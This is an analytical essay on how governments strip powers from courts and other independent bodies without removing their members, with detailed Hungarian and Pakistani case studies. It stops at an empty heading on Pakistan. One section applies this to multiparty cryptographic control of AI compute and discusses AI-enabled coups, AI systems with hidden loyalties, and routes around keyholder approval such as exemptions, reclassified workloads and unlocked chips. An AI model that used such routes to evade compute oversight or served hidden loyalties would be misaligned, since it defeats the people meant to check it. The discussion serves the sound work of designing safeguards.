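# Taking Powers Away from Independent Bodies Without Replacing Their Members, and What It Means for Control of AI Compute

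## How a body can lose its power while its members stay

An independent body is a court, board, regulator or council whose members decide without instructions from the people they check. Constitutional courts are the best-known kind, and their judges can refuse to apply a law that conflicts with the constitution. Audit offices, election commissions and boards that hear civil servants' appeals do similar work on narrower subjects. A government that keeps losing before such a body has two broad options. It can target the members by dismissing them, pressuring them or outnumbering them with loyal colleagues, or it can leave every member in place and take away the body's power to decide.

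Governments usually have reasons to tolerate independent courts, and *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing* (Versteeg 2026) describes several. Politicians who expect to lose an election want a court that will protect them afterwards, which the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg has described as a form of political insurance. Investors also want independent courts, and on one account President Anwar Sadat of Egypt created an independent constitutional court to attract foreign capital. A final arbiter also prevents fights over the rules themselves. Supporters of Al Gore may have accepted the Supreme Court's decision in *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election, because they feared that undermining the Court would lead to something worse. These reasons give a court little protection once a determined majority has turned against it, because judges rely on the executive to carry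 out their rulings, including those against the executive.

### Capture and bypass

Scholars of comparative law distinguish a court's independence from its power. *The DNA of Constitutional Justice in Latin America* (Brinks and Blass, 2018) compares systems of constitutional justice on their autonomy from the governing coalition and, separately, on the scope of their authority. Scope depends on which subjects a court can rule on, who can bring a case, and whether its rulings have decisive force. A limit on any of these can keep a court away from "the most crucial political questions of the day". A court's role in a country's politics depends on both autonomy and authority, so a court with a great deal of autonomy but almost no authority may have very little influence.

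A government can attack either property. Capture means gaining control of a body by changing, pressuring or replacing its members, and it lowers the body's autonomy. Bypass means getting a decision made without the body's consent while its members stay in office, and it usually narrows the body's scope. *How Courts Die* (Sobreira 2026), a study of six countries whose governments attacked their highest courts, makes nearly the same distinction. Sobreira calls a court's membership its subjective dimension, which a government can attack by adding seats for loyal judges, retiring other judges early, or extending the terms of allies already on the bench. The objective dimension covers the court's powers, procedures and money.

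Some measures don't fit clearly into either category. In Poland, the Law and Justice government raised the number of judges the constitutional court needed to decide a case. The court was already short of judges, so the new quorum would in practice have stopped its work, although the law dismissed nobody and removed no subject from the court's jurisdiction. The judges struck down the law.

Spain's courts were independent but had little to decide in the last years of Francisco Franco's dictatorship. Toharia (1975), in *Judicial Independence in an Authoritarian Regime*, surveyed Spanish judges and found more ideological variety than one would expect under a dictator. Judges entered the profession through competitive examinations and rose mostly by seniority. Nobody could move a judge from his post against his will. The government could choose freely only for the top positions, such as seats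 on the Supreme Court. One judge told Toharia that he and his colleagues were "independent because they are powerless".

Franco's government had put politically sensitive cases outside the ordinary courts, in special tribunals whose judges it could appoint and remove as it liked. Among these tribunals, the labour courts alone took in 86,233 new cases in 1967, compared with 64,384 for the ordinary courts of first instance. Military tribunals tried civilians as well as soldiers, and in the late 1950s civilians made up well over a third of the people they convicted. Toharia adds that judges in most civil-law countries had little say in public affairs to begin with, so the regime further reduced a role that was already small.

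Toharia also tentatively proposed sorting political systems by how independent their ordinary judges are and how broad those judges' jurisdiction is, meaning the range of matters they have legal authority to decide. Democracies would tend to have independent judges with a broad jurisdiction. Totalitarian states would keep the broad jurisdiction but control the judges. Franco's Spain had independent judges with a narrow jurisdiction. Franco still needed reliable judges to staff the special tribunals, but there the government could appoint whomever it wanted. Many bypasses similarly depend on an act of capture elsewhere.

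### Four ways around

A government, or anyone else whom an independent body can block, has four ways of getting round it.

An exemption puts certain subjects, actors or purposes outside the body's authority, as when Hungary's parliament removed many fiscal matters from the Constitutional Court's jurisdiction after 2010. A transfer moves the decision to another body, new or existing. In 1963 Franco's government moved trials for offences such as illegal propaganda to a new State Security Tribunal, whose judges it chose. Lawyers call both exemptions and transfers jurisdiction stripping when a law or constitutional amendment takes the matter away from a court.

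Reclassification gives something a different legal label so that the body's authority no longer applies to it. A 1947 Spanish law sent terrorism cases to the military courts and defined terrorism so loosely that, as Toharia observed, it could include a bank robbery. The last move is to act where the body has no authority. Ansari (2026) gives a commercial example in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*: if one cloud provider cuts off a customer's access to AI chips, the customer can go to a provider in a less regulated country.

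The moves differ in who can make them. Exemption and transfer normally require a legislature to act, which means a vote and some publicity. An official with discretion over a label can often reclassify something alone, and going abroad may require only a contract.

One reason a government might take powers away from a body instead of appointing its own people to it is that it doesn't have to wait for a vacancy or create one. Franklin Roosevelt's 1937 plan to enlarge the United States Supreme Court would have given him six new justices, but it failed in the face of intense hostility, despite his landslide the year before. Removing a subject from a court's jurisdiction requires no dismissals or appointments, so opponents have no ousted judge to rally around.

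The body also still looks intact, which is useful to those who took its powers. Franco's regime could claim to respect the rule of law because, in Toharia's words, the traditional test was that courts "be independent, not that they be strong". An investor or a foreign government can see quite easily whether judges have secure tenure, but finding out which cases never reach them takes more work.

A change to a body's powers can also be so technical that its political purpose is hard to see. *The Global Assault on the Judiciary* (Haggard and Tiede, 2024), which draws on data from 98 countries over 31 years, concludes that attacks on courts usually proceed through legislation or constitutional amendment, and that these changes are "often highly technical" enough to hide their political purpose. The finding covers attacks on judges' appointments as well as on courts' powers, but rules about jurisdiction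 are especially easy to use this way, because nearly every legal system has them and few voters could name one.

These advantages are real but not guaranteed. In 2023 Israel's government proposed to give politicians power over judicial appointments and to limit what judges could strike down, and large protests continued for much of that year. Parliament passed an amendment that barred the Supreme Court from reviewing whether government decisions were reasonable, but the Court struck it down in early 2024. In India, Indira Gandhi's government held 352 of 518 seats in parliament in 1971 when it set out to put certain matters beyond judicial review. The Supreme Court responded by ruling that even a constitutional amendment may not destroy the constitution's basic structure. A court that can still review changes to its own powers can resist those changes, at least where the government is willing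 to obey its rulings.

### Telling retaliation from reform

Legislatures can take jurisdiction away from a court without meaning to weaken it. They create specialist courts to clear backlogs, for example, and move whole fields of law from one court to another. Sobreira accepts that a society may change what its constitutional court decides, or who may bring a case, as long as the court can still check the other branches. It is difficult to recognise when a change takes away that ability.

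Versteeg's test of a court's independence is whether its judges can constrain politicians "when it matters most" without suffering retaliation. An independent court may still respond to public opinion or lack the last word. Canada's parliament, for example, can override decisions of its Supreme Court, which scholars nonetheless regard as independent. To apply the test, Versteeg recommends following one country over time rather than comparing courts across countries. A change that reduces a court's ability to rule against the governing majority is usually a sign of danger, especially if it follows rulings the majority disliked.

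The order of events is useful evidence because it is public and hard to disguise, but it can mislead. A government that expects to lose may act before the court has ruled on anything, and a newly created body has made no rulings that could provoke retaliation. In such cases only the first half of the test can be applied, which is the effect on the body's ability to say no. Sobreira would also look at what politicians say about their aims. That works well with someone like Jarosław Kaczyński, the leader of Law and Justice, who promised "Budapest in Warsaw" four years before his party came to power. It works less well with a government that says it is correcting an old mistake.

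### Several keys for large AI workloads

Courts and boards rely on other people to obey their decisions. Some researchers have proposed a check on artificial intelligence that would not depend on obedience in the same way, because the computer chips themselves would enforce it. The proposal concerns compute, the processing power of AI chips, which developers need to train and run AI models.

People argue for dividing control over compute partly because they worry about seizures of power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) observes that even dictators have always needed other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can stall. AI systems able to replace those people would remove this restraint, and Forethought identifies three resulting dangers. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves. Someone inside an AI project could build in loyalties that nobody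 else detects. A few executives or officials could have exclusive access to systems that surpass human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking.

Compute is most directly relevant to exclusive access. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system. Anyone with sole authority over how the company's chips are used would decide what all those copies work on. Forethought therefore wants developers to share their most capable systems with several independent parties and to disclose how they are using their compute. Giving outsiders a say before a large workload starts would go further.

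That further step is multiparty control, in which a workload runs only if a set number of keyholders approve it. A keyholder is a person or institution whose cryptographic approval the chips require. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as sharing out a metaphorical "start switch".

1. Manufacturers modify the chips and their software so that they can check digital signatures. Each keyholder has a secret key that produces signatures, and the chips hold matching public keys, which can verify a signature but cannot create one.
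2. A developer that wants to carry out a large training run tells the keyholders what it intends to do.
3. Each keyholder assesses the risk and either signs the workload or withholds its signature.
4. The chips look for the signatures and begin processing only if all of them are present.

Sastry and colleagues suggest government regulators, independent auditors or an international body as possible keyholders. Other versions would require approval from only a majority of a fixed group of governments. A majority rule prevents one member from blocking everything, but it also gives someone seeking approval fewer members to persuade.

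Keyholders would have to know enough about a training run to judge it, and developers regard much of that information as a trade secret. Sastry and colleagues hope that zero-knowledge proofs could help, since these cryptographic methods could let a developer prove a statement about a run without revealing the data behind it. They are also concerned that multiparty control, though it would make it harder for one actor to do something dangerous alone, would give great power to everyone with a veto. Such vetoes have held up desirable projects in other fields. Versteeg warns that a court which obstructs the political process too often may come to seem more trouble than it is worth. Similarly, keyholders who turned down many harmless workloads would give both developers and governments a motive to bypass them.

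Sastry and colleagues cite permissive action links as a precedent. These security systems keep a nuclear weapon locked until several authorised people release it, which guards against mistakes as well as malice. The locks themselves are more comparable than the conditions in which they would be used. The people who can release a warhead serve a single government, which knows how many warheads it has. Compute keyholders would be independent of one another, and their locks would have to be on chips that private companies buy in large numbers for many purposes, most of them harmless.

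In April 2026, Ansari rated twenty hardware mechanisms for governing AI on a four-step scale and put multiparty control on the lowest step, "speculative", with the comment "No prototype exists". Sastry and colleagues had also called it speculative two years earlier, and thought that only extreme scenarios might justify it. Some of the components are further along. Ansari describes a circuit design that needs only about 40,000 transistors to check a signature, compared with the 80 billion on a leading AI chip. Ansari also places licences from a single authority one step higher, among the mechanisms that require research and development.

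Some of the open questions on Ansari's list are about engineering, such as how to manage the keys and how much delay the approvals would add. Others are about institutions, such as who selects the signatories and what happens when one of them does not reply. If the chips treat silence as refusal, a vacancy can stop all work, much as the Polish quorum would have done. If they treat it as consent, anyone who can keep a signatory from replying does not need its approval.

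Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, and expects more from safeguards that no one can remove alone, including some enforced by technology. A signature requirement seems to be one of these, since neither a president nor a chief executive can forge a missing signature if the cryptography is sound. But they wouldn't need to forge one if the workload fell outside covered compute, the chips and workloads to which the requirement applies. A defence ministry might obtain an exemption for its own projects, or a new law might give the power of approval to a friendlier council. A developer might label a training run as something else, or rent chips that never had the lock. In each case, all the original keyholders could still be in office with working keys. Forethought also expects that exclusive access to advanced AI would help with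 "identifying legal vulnerabilities in constitutional safeguards", so the people most motivated to find such openings might also have the best tools for finding them.

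## Hungary, 2010–2026: tax and budget laws put beyond constitutional review

In November 2010, three weeks after the Constitutional Court struck down a tax, Hungary's parliament took most questions about taxes and budgets away from the Court. For almost sixteen years, the Court could not annul a tax law for violating the right to property, even if its judges concluded that it did. A different majority gave those questions back to the Court in July 2026.

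Fidesz, the party of Viktor Orbán, governed for nearly all of this period. It and a small ally won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament in April 2010. Hungary's parliament has a single chamber, and two-thirds of its members can amend the constitution without a referendum. With that majority, the two parties could both pass a tax and decide which objections to it a court could hear.

The Court had a strong reputation at the time. It began work in 1990 and abolished the death penalty that year, in a ruling that inspired constitutional courts in South Africa, Lithuania, Albania and Ukraine, according to the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Fourth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2013). The Venice Commission is a group of constitutional lawyers who advise the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which Hungary belongs. Its opinion describes how Fidesz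 reduced the Court's powers up to 2013. The Government of Hungary (2013) answered a draft of the opinion almost point by point.

### The severance tax

In the summer of 2010 Parliament imposed a 98 per cent tax on severance payments above two million forints, then about €7,000, to people leaving public-sector jobs. The tax applied retroactively from the start of that year. Its supporters said it would recover excessive payoffs to officials of the previous government, but it also affected ordinary public servants with long careers. To protect the tax from challenge, Parliament had first amended the constitution to allow retroactive taxes on income received contrary to "good morals".

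On 26 October 2010 the Constitutional Court annulled the tax anyway. It held that a payment made under the law in force could not count as contrary to good morals. (The Venice Commission dates the decision to 28 October, when the official gazette published it.)

János Lázár, who led the Fidesz group in Parliament, responded the same day by proposing to remove from the Court's jurisdiction every subject on which the constitution forbade a referendum. In November, Parliament passed a narrower version by 261 votes to 103. The Court could now review budget and tax laws only for violations of a few named rights.

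The choice of laws still followed Lázár's idea. Constitute's *Hungary 2011 (rev. 2016)* (2011), an English text of the constitution that Parliament adopted the following year, lists subjects barred from referendums. They include the budget, central taxes, duties, contributions, customs and the central conditions for local taxes. Parliament put laws on these same subjects largely beyond the Court's reach. Voters could not overturn a tax law by referendum, and now the Court could overturn one only in unusual cases.

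In the same month Parliament amended the clause on retroactive taxes a second time, expressly allowing them to reach back five years. It then re-enacted the 98 per cent tax to cover payments made since 2005.

The Court could still protect some rights, including human dignity, and in May 2011 it relied on that right to annul the part of the tax that applied to earlier years. It found that taking money people had lawfully received in tax years long since closed was incompatible with their dignity. Parliament kept the tax for payments from 2010 onwards.

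One of those who still had to pay was a civil servant known in court records as N.K.M., whose ministry dismissed her in 2011 after some thirty years of service. The tax took about 52 per cent of her total severance pay, when the general income tax rate was 16 per cent. She applied to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which ruled in *N.K.M. v. Hungary* in May 2013 that the tax had violated her right to property. That right was not on the Constitutional Court's list. The Strasbourg court could award her compensation but could not annul the Hungarian law.

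In its reply to the Venice Commission, however, the government cited the 98 per cent tax as proof that the Court could still protect fundamental rights in fiscal matters. The dignity ruling does show that a determined court can protect some people even when it may apply only a short list of rights. But the ruling helped only people taxed retroactively, and someone in N.K.M.'s position had to seek a remedy abroad.

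The timing makes it hard to accept fiscal concern as the main reason for limiting the Court. Lázár proposed the limit within hours of a ruling his party disliked, and Parliament restored the annulled tax on severance pay alongside it. Nearly all the signs of retaliation that Versteeg recommends looking for were present. Still, a government might reasonably worry about judges deciding how much it could spend. The Court had struck down parts of an austerity programme during a financial crisis in 1995, and Hungary was again under pressure to reduce its deficit in 2010.

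### What Article 37(4) left to the Court

The new constitution, called the Fundamental Law, took effect on 1 January 2012 and kept the exemption as Article 37(4). It applied to Acts of Parliament on the central budget and its implementation, central taxes, duties, contributions and customs duties, and the central conditions for local taxes. While public debt exceeded half of gross domestic product (GDP), the Court could annul such an Act for its content only if it violated rights in one of these four groups:

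- freedom of thought, conscience and religion
- life and human dignity
- the protection of personal data
- rights that come with Hungarian citizenship

The Court could also annul one of these Acts if Parliament had broken the constitution's procedural rules in passing it. It could not annul one for violating the right to property, treating similar taxpayers differently or undermining legal certainty, which are the grounds taxpayers usually rely on when they challenge a tax.

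Because the exemption depended on the type of law, it also gave legislators a reason to prefer taxes to other instruments. The Court could review an outright ban on an activity against the whole constitution, but a heavy tax on the same activity would receive much less scrutiny. In 2018 Parliament introduced a 25 per cent "special immigration tax" on funding for activities it regarded as promoting immigration. In a joint opinion, the Venice Commission and the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe considered the tax an unjustified interference with free expression and association, neither of which was among the four groups of rights in Article 37(4).

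The government pointed out that several other routes to the Court remained open. The Court could review any budget or tax Act in full before it came into force. It could review government decrees in full at any time, and it could check whether an Act conflicted with an international treaty.

Most taxpayers could not use these routes. Parliament or the President of the Republic, whom Parliament elects, had to request review before promulgation. Full review of decrees did not help against a tax set by Act of Parliament. The treaty route was more promising because the European Convention on Human Rights protects property. A judge with a relevant case, a few officeholders and groups of MPs could request review under a treaty, but a taxpayer had no right to demand it.

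### A temporary limit that never lapsed

Article 37(4) was formally temporary, since full review would return once public debt no longer exceeded half of GDP. Debt was about 80 per cent of GDP in 2010 and fell slowly for most of the decade, reaching a low of about 65 per cent at the end of 2019. The pandemic pushed it back to almost 80 per cent, and in 2024 it was still above 70. The limit on review therefore applied without interruption from January 2012 until Parliament repealed the whole provision.

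The target was so far away that a government could follow a fairly careful budget policy for years without reaching it, so the exemption could last without anyone manipulating the figures. A government that came close could also partly control whether it reached the target, because it decides how much to borrow. Anyone drafting a temporary exemption from a rule on AI compute would face a similar difficulty if the exemption ended only when some measure, such as a rival country's stock of chips, fell below a fixed level.

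The Venice Commission had objected to the condition's logic as early as 2011. It thought the text suggested that reducing debt was so important that Parliament might pursue it even through unconstitutional laws.

In March 2013 Parliament passed the Fourth Amendment to the Fundamental Law, which added Article 37(5). Under the new paragraph, laws that had come into force while debt was above the limit would remain subject to paragraph (4) for "such period" even after debt had fallen.

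The Commission took this to mean that a tax law passed in a year of high debt would stay protected permanently. The government said the Commission had completely misread the paragraph. It said that once debt fell below half of GDP, the Court could review the older laws in full but could annul them only for the future. Under this reading, the state would have to stop collecting an unconstitutional tax, but people who had paid it during the years of high debt would not get their money back.

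The wording gives the government's reading some support, because "such period" could refer to a law's effects during the years of high debt rather than to the law as a whole. But if the drafters had meant only to rule out refunds, they could have written that. The Commission replied that it could not find the government's meaning in the English text, acknowledged that the translation might be wrong, and offered to look at a revised one. In its final conclusions, also given in the Venice Commission's *Hungary* summary, it maintained that the amendment shielded potentially unconstitutional laws "even when budgetary problems have subsided". The Court never had to choose between the readings because debt never fell far enough.

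### An invented tax under these rules

Suppose that in 2015 Parliament had passed a 60 per cent tax on the previous year's income of private tutoring companies, and had set the size limits so that only one company, owned by a well-known critic of the government, had to pay. Suppose the same Act had also required the company to give the tax office the names and addresses of all its pupils.

Debt was about 76 per cent of GDP in 2015, and the Act created a central tax, so Article 37(4) would have applied. The Court's powers would then have depended on which objection it was considering.

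| Objection to the tax | Could the Court annul on this ground in 2015? |
|---|---|
| It takes most of a year's income from the company | No; property was not on the list |
| It singles out one company | No; equal treatment was not on the list |
| It applies to income the company had already earned | Probably not; the severance ruling relied on human dignity, which a company does not have |
| The tax office has no need for the pupils' names | Yes, but only the provision on names |
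| Parliament left out a compulsory stage of the procedure | Yes, the whole Act |
| The tax conflicts with the European Convention on Human Rights | Yes, if a judge or another qualified applicant asked for a review |

The pupils would probably have kept their privacy and the company would have paid the tax. Its owner could have complained to the European Court of Human Rights and perhaps received compensation several years later. If the finance ministry had filled in the details by decree, the Constitutional Court could have reviewed the decree against the whole constitution, but annulling it would have left the tax itself in place.

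If debt had fallen to 49 per cent of GDP in 2024, the tax would have remained protected under the Venice Commission's reading, because it dated from a year of high debt. Under the government's reading, the Court could have struck it down from 2024 onwards, but the state would have kept nine years of revenue. The government's reading would not have helped the company, because the tax covered only a single year's income.

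### Other limits in the Fourth Amendment

Article 37(5) was a small part of the Fourth Amendment, which Parliament adopted on 11 March 2013. Much of the rest came from the Transitional Provisions, a separate document that Parliament had passed alongside the new constitution. In December 2012 the Constitutional Court annulled a large part of that document on formal grounds, because many of its rules were not transitional. The government argued that this ruling obliged Parliament to move the rules into the constitution. The Venice Commission disagreed, noting that the Court had only told Parliament to consider which of the rules were still needed and at what level of law they belonged.

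Parliament can get around a constitutional court without changing its jurisdiction by putting a rule into the constitution. If the court annuls a law for conflicting with the constitution, parliament can amend the constitution to permit what the law did. The judges can still hear a case about the law, but they must judge it against a text that now allows it.

The severance tax was an early example. Parliament also amended the constitution to let trainee judges hand down judgments after the Court annulled a rule allowing this. In November 2012 the Court ruled that the state should treat homelessness as a social problem and not punish it. Four months later the Fourth Amendment allowed local councils to ban people from living in certain public places. It also touched on earlier rulings about the definition of the family, the recognition of churches, political advertising and conditions on student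 grants.

The government denied overruling the Court and said it had only returned to subjects the Court had ruled on. It argued that most of the new clauses merely allowed Parliament or local councils to legislate, and that the Court could still review the resulting legislation. It also quoted an earlier opinion on Belgium in which the Venice Commission itself had said that no general standard prevents a constitutional amendment from going against a court's decision.

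The defence is persuasive for the student grant rules. The Court had annulled them because they were in a government decree and not an Act, so a new Act would have answered its objection. The defence is less persuasive for the severance tax, where Parliament changed the constitution to bring back a tax that the Court had just annulled. The Venice Commission accepted that amending the constitution is a legitimate counterweight to a constitutional court if it happens in particular cases, after wide debate and with broad agreement. But it objected to Hungary's routine use of amendments, which threatened to deprive the Court of "its main function as the guardian of constitutionality". PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, called it "unacceptable" that the amendment knowingly included provisions the Court had already declared unconstitutional.

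Hungarian ministers also pointed to Austria, whose parliament had often amended its constitution in response to court rulings. The Commission replied that Austria's court had kept the final say, and in 2001 had annulled a constitutional provision that prevented it from reviewing certain laws.

Hungary's Court might have tried to do the same. In its December 2012 decision, it had suggested that it might examine the content of constitutional amendments as well as the way Parliament adopted them. The Fourth Amendment ruled this out by changing Article 24(5) so that the Court may review an amendment only for compliance with the procedural rules on its adoption and promulgation. The government presented this as an extension of the Court's powers, because earlier case law had allowed no review of amendments at all. Most European countries do not let courts judge the content of amendments either,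 as the Commission acknowledged. But the rule was unusually powerful in Hungary because Parliament amended the constitution so easily and so often. A two-thirds majority could shield almost any rule from review of its content by putting it in the constitution.

The Fourth Amendment also repealed all the Constitutional Court's rulings from before 2012 but preserved their legal effects. Within months the Court was citing its old decisions anyway, and the government was able to list several examples. *Main concerns regarding the 4th Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2013), an early critique, therefore overstated the effect of the repeal when it described it as a practical ban on citing two decades of case law. The Venice Commission was more worried about ordinary judges, who had relied on the older rulings as settled guidance and no longer knew which of them still applied.

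Two further changes put pressure on the judges without removing any subject from their review. When an ordinary judge asked the Constitutional Court whether a law was constitutional, the Court had thirty days to answer, a deadline the Commission thought extremely difficult to meet. Under the new Article 37(6), Parliament had to introduce a special tax if, while debt was high, a court judgment cost the state more than the budget could cover. This applied to judgments of any court, including the Constitutional Court and the European Union's Court of Justice.

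The government argued that Parliament could always raise taxes to meet an unexpected bill, and that Hungary needed to keep its finances in order if it wanted to join the euro. The Commission saw a threat to judicial independence, because taxpayers would blame the judges for a tax made necessary by an unlawful act of the government or Parliament. A similar clause in the Transitional Provisions had apparently never been used, but judges would still know that an expensive ruling could lead to such a tax.

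### Moving cases to other courts

The government also tried to change which court heard a case. A 2011 law allowed the chief prosecutor to choose the court in which to bring charges. The Constitutional Court annulled it that December as contrary to the European Convention on Human Rights. Parliament restored the power almost immediately through the Transitional Provisions, which also gave a similar power to the president of the National Office for the Judiciary, the body that administers Hungary's courts. Parliament elected this official to a nine-year term by a two-thirds majority.

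The Fourth Amendment dropped the prosecutor's power but let the head of the judicial office keep moving cases from the court that would normally hear them to another court of the same rank. The official purpose was to relieve overloaded courts, especially in Budapest. The Venice Commission considered the system incompatible with the principle of the lawful judge, under which rules fixed in advance, rather than an official's choice, should decide who hears a case. An official who knew which courts were likely to be sympathetic could send a case to one of them without dismissing any judge, and the parties would find it very hard to prove that this was the reason for the transfer.

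On 7 June 2013, a week before the Commission adopted its opinion, the government announced that it would abolish both the case transfers and the tax on court judgments. It also promised to extend the thirty-day deadline to ninety. Parliament carried this out in September 2013 through the Fifth Amendment. A separate bill to adapt other laws to the Fourth Amendment, the Országgyűlés' *egyes törvényeknek az Alaptörvény negyedik módosításával összefüggő módosításáról* (2013), provided for the repeal of the matching sections in the codes of civil and criminal procedure. (The Országgyűlés is Hungary's parliament.)

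The concessions did not return cases that had already been transferred, and in 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Miracle Europe Kft v. Hungary* that one such transfer had denied a company a tribunal established by law. The government gave up a tax it had apparently never imposed and a transfer power that had drawn constant criticism. It kept the ban on reviewing the content of amendments, the rules it had written into the constitution, and Article 37(4) and (5).

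A larger transfer nearly happened in 2018. Parliament amended the constitution to allow a separate system of administrative courts, and in December it passed a law to create them. These courts would have taken over disputes between citizens and the state, including cases about taxes, elections, public contracts and the right to protest. The justice minister would have had a large say in appointing their judges and setting their budgets. As with Franco's special tribunals, judges in the ordinary courts would have kept their posts but no longer heard politically sensitive cases.

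The new courts were due to open in January 2020. The Venice Commission criticised the minister's powers in March 2019, and European institutions and other governments raised similar concerns. The government postponed the plan indefinitely that summer and abandoned it in the autumn. In December Parliament removed the constitutional basis for the courts.

Also in December 2019, Parliament passed an Act that did not require any new courts. It allowed public authorities that had lost a case in the ordinary courts to complain to the Constitutional Court. Normally only private people and organisations can bring such complaints, because constitutional rights exist to protect them from the state. A tax office or ministry could now ask for another ruling on a final judgment against it.

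The Court still could not protect a company from an unfair tax, but it could now set aside judgments against the tax office. This change makes more sense given that parliaments with Fidesz majorities had elected every judge on the Court by 2019. A government has less reason to take matters away from a court it has filled with its own choices, and may even want to send it more. In May 2023, when the European Union made judicial reforms a condition for releasing funds, Parliament withdrew the authorities' right to complain but left the exemption for tax and budget laws in place.

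### The repeal of July 2026

Fidesz lost power in April 2026 to Péter Magyar's TISZA party, which won its own two-thirds majority. On 13 July Parliament passed the Seventeenth Amendment by 139 votes to six while Fidesz boycotted the session (bne IntelliNews, *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok*, 2026). Among many other changes, the amendment removed the President of the Republic and reintroduced a retirement age of seventy, which ended the terms of four constitutional judges. It also repealed Article 37(4) and (5), in one line of a list of nineteen deletions (Országgyűlés, *Magyarország Alaptörvényének tizenhetedik módosítása*, 2026).

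This repeal was among the least controversial parts of the package. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) welcomed it "unequivocally" but criticised much else in the draft. The law firm CMS (2026) told its clients that the Court could once again examine whether taxes, duties, contributions and customs rules complied with the whole constitution. The repeal removed both paragraphs, so they no longer protect older laws, and the amendment's transitional rules concern only officeholders. A judge with a pending case about a tax from 2015 could presumably now refer it to the Court on any constitutional ground, although the Court has not yet settled how far it will reopen old taxes.

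The objections were mostly about method. The government gave the public five days to comment on the draft, although the Committee argued that Hungarian law required at least eight. Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, criticised the haste and the very short official explanations, but agreed that restoring the Court's jurisdiction strengthened checks and balances. All three work for the Committee, so their support is not a separate endorsement. Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*, found it paradoxical that the government was undoing Fidesz's work through the kind of rapid constitutional changes that critics had long attacked Fidesz for making.

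The new majority kept the limit in Article 24(5) but allowed one more official to request a review. In its decision Alkotmánybíróság (2026), the Constitutional Court again said it could review constitutional amendments only on procedure. That limit protected the Seventeenth Amendment from the Court, as it had protected the amendments that Fidesz passed.

The amendment also deleted Article 44(3), which had given the Budget Council a veto over the state budget. The Council consists of the governor of the central bank, the head of the State Audit Office and a chair appointed by the President of the Republic. Under the constitution, as long as public debt exceeds half of GDP, Parliament may pass only a budget that reduces the debt-to-GDP ratio. Parliament had needed the Council's consent to pass a budget, so that the Council could enforce this rule. The amendment kept the Council and its members,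 but the Council can no longer stop a budget.

The government feared that people appointed under Fidesz would use the veto against it. Gizińska explains that if Parliament has not adopted a budget by the end of March, the President may dissolve it, so a refusal by the Council could have led to new elections only months after a decisive vote. The Venice Commission had already questioned in 2011 whether a parliament's budget should depend on the consent of a body with so little democratic legitimacy.

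On the other hand, the danger was still hypothetical, because the Council had not yet refused the new government a budget. The worst case also required a hostile President, and the same amendment removed the President and let Parliament choose a successor. A milder change could have dealt with the remaining risk, for example by letting Parliament override the Council after a delay or by limiting the veto to clear breaches of the debt rule. Instead, a government with a two-thirds majority freed itself from an outside check on its borrowing. In Gizińska's account, critics said little about this and focused mainly on the early removal of the President and a new limit on MPs' terms.

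Restoring the Court's jurisdiction may make up for part of the loss. The debt rule is still in the constitution, and the Court can now annul a budget that breaks it, which Article 37(4) had prevented. A quarter of MPs can ask it to do so. Fidesz, which had removed budgets from the Court's review, holds 52 of the 199 seats, so it can challenge the new government's budgets on its own.

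## Pakistan, 2024–2026: constitutional cases moved to a new court

In November 2025, Pakistan moved constitutional questions from its Supreme Court to a new court, whose first judges were selected by the prime minister. The Supreme Court now mainly hears ordinary civil and criminal appeals. Pakistan still has a court for every constitutional question, whereas Hungary's exemption left most taxpayers with no domestic court that could protect their property from a tax.

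In October 2024, Parliament passed the 26th Amendment, which reserved constitutional cases for selected judges within the Supreme Court. In November 2025, the 27th Amendment moved those cases to a separate Federal Constitutional Court (FCC), whose decisions bind the Supreme Court.

### What the Supreme Court could decide

Before October 2024, the Supreme Court settled disputes between the federal government and the provinces, advised the president on questions of law and heard appeals from the High Courts. Article 184(3) of the constitution also let it enforce fundamental rights directly in matters of public importance. The judges had long read this as permission to open cases on their own initiative (*suo motu*).

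The Court removed Prime Minister Yousaf Raza Gilani of the Pakistan Peoples Party (PPP) in 2012 and Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif of the Pakistan Muslim League (Nawaz), or PML-N, in 2017. Those are the two main parties in the present government. In Sharif's case the judges acted under Article 184(3), so he had neither a trial nor an ordinary appeal. Politicians could reasonably object to this power without wanting a weak court.

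Two later rulings were more immediate problems for the government. In October 2023 the Court held that military courts could not try civilians accused of attacking army property during riots that May. In July 2024 eight of thirteen judges held that the Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), the party of the jailed former prime minister Imran Khan, was entitled to a share of the seats in parliament that the constitution reserves for women and non-Muslims. Parties receive these seats according to how many other seats they win. The PTI had lost its ballot symbol before the February 2024 election and its candidates had run as independents, so the election commission had given the PTI's share to other parties.

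That judgment cost the governing coalition its two-thirds majority in the National Assembly, the lower house. Constitutional amendments need two-thirds of both houses.

### Constitutional benches inside the existing court

The coalition had wanted a separate constitutional court in the autumn of 2024 but did not have the votes. It settled for "constitutional benches", groups of Supreme Court judges who alone could hear disputes between governments, direct petitions about fundamental rights and the main constitutional appeals. The Judicial Commission, which nominates senior judges, chose the judges for these benches.

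Judges had held a majority on the Commission, as the International Commission of Jurists' *Pakistan* (2025) explains, until the same amendment added four members of parliament and a fifth person nominated by the Assembly's speaker. The amendment also ended the rule that the most senior judge became chief justice. Instead, a committee of twelve parliamentarians would meet in private and choose from the three most senior judges. The committee passed over Mansoor Ali Shah, who wrote the reserved-seats judgment and had been days away from becoming chief justice. According to *Major judicial and constitutional reforms*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), the amendment also ended the Court's power to open cases on its own initiative and limited chief justices to three years in office.

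No Supreme Court judge was removed, but the Commission could now keep any of them off constitutional cases. It put Aminuddin Khan, who had dissented in the reserved-seats case, in charge of the benches. In May 2025 a bench under him overturned an earlier ruling against military trials of civilians. In June another bench reversed the reserved-seats judgment and gave the disputed seats to the PTI's rivals, which restored the coalition's two-thirds majority.

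### Six days in November 2025

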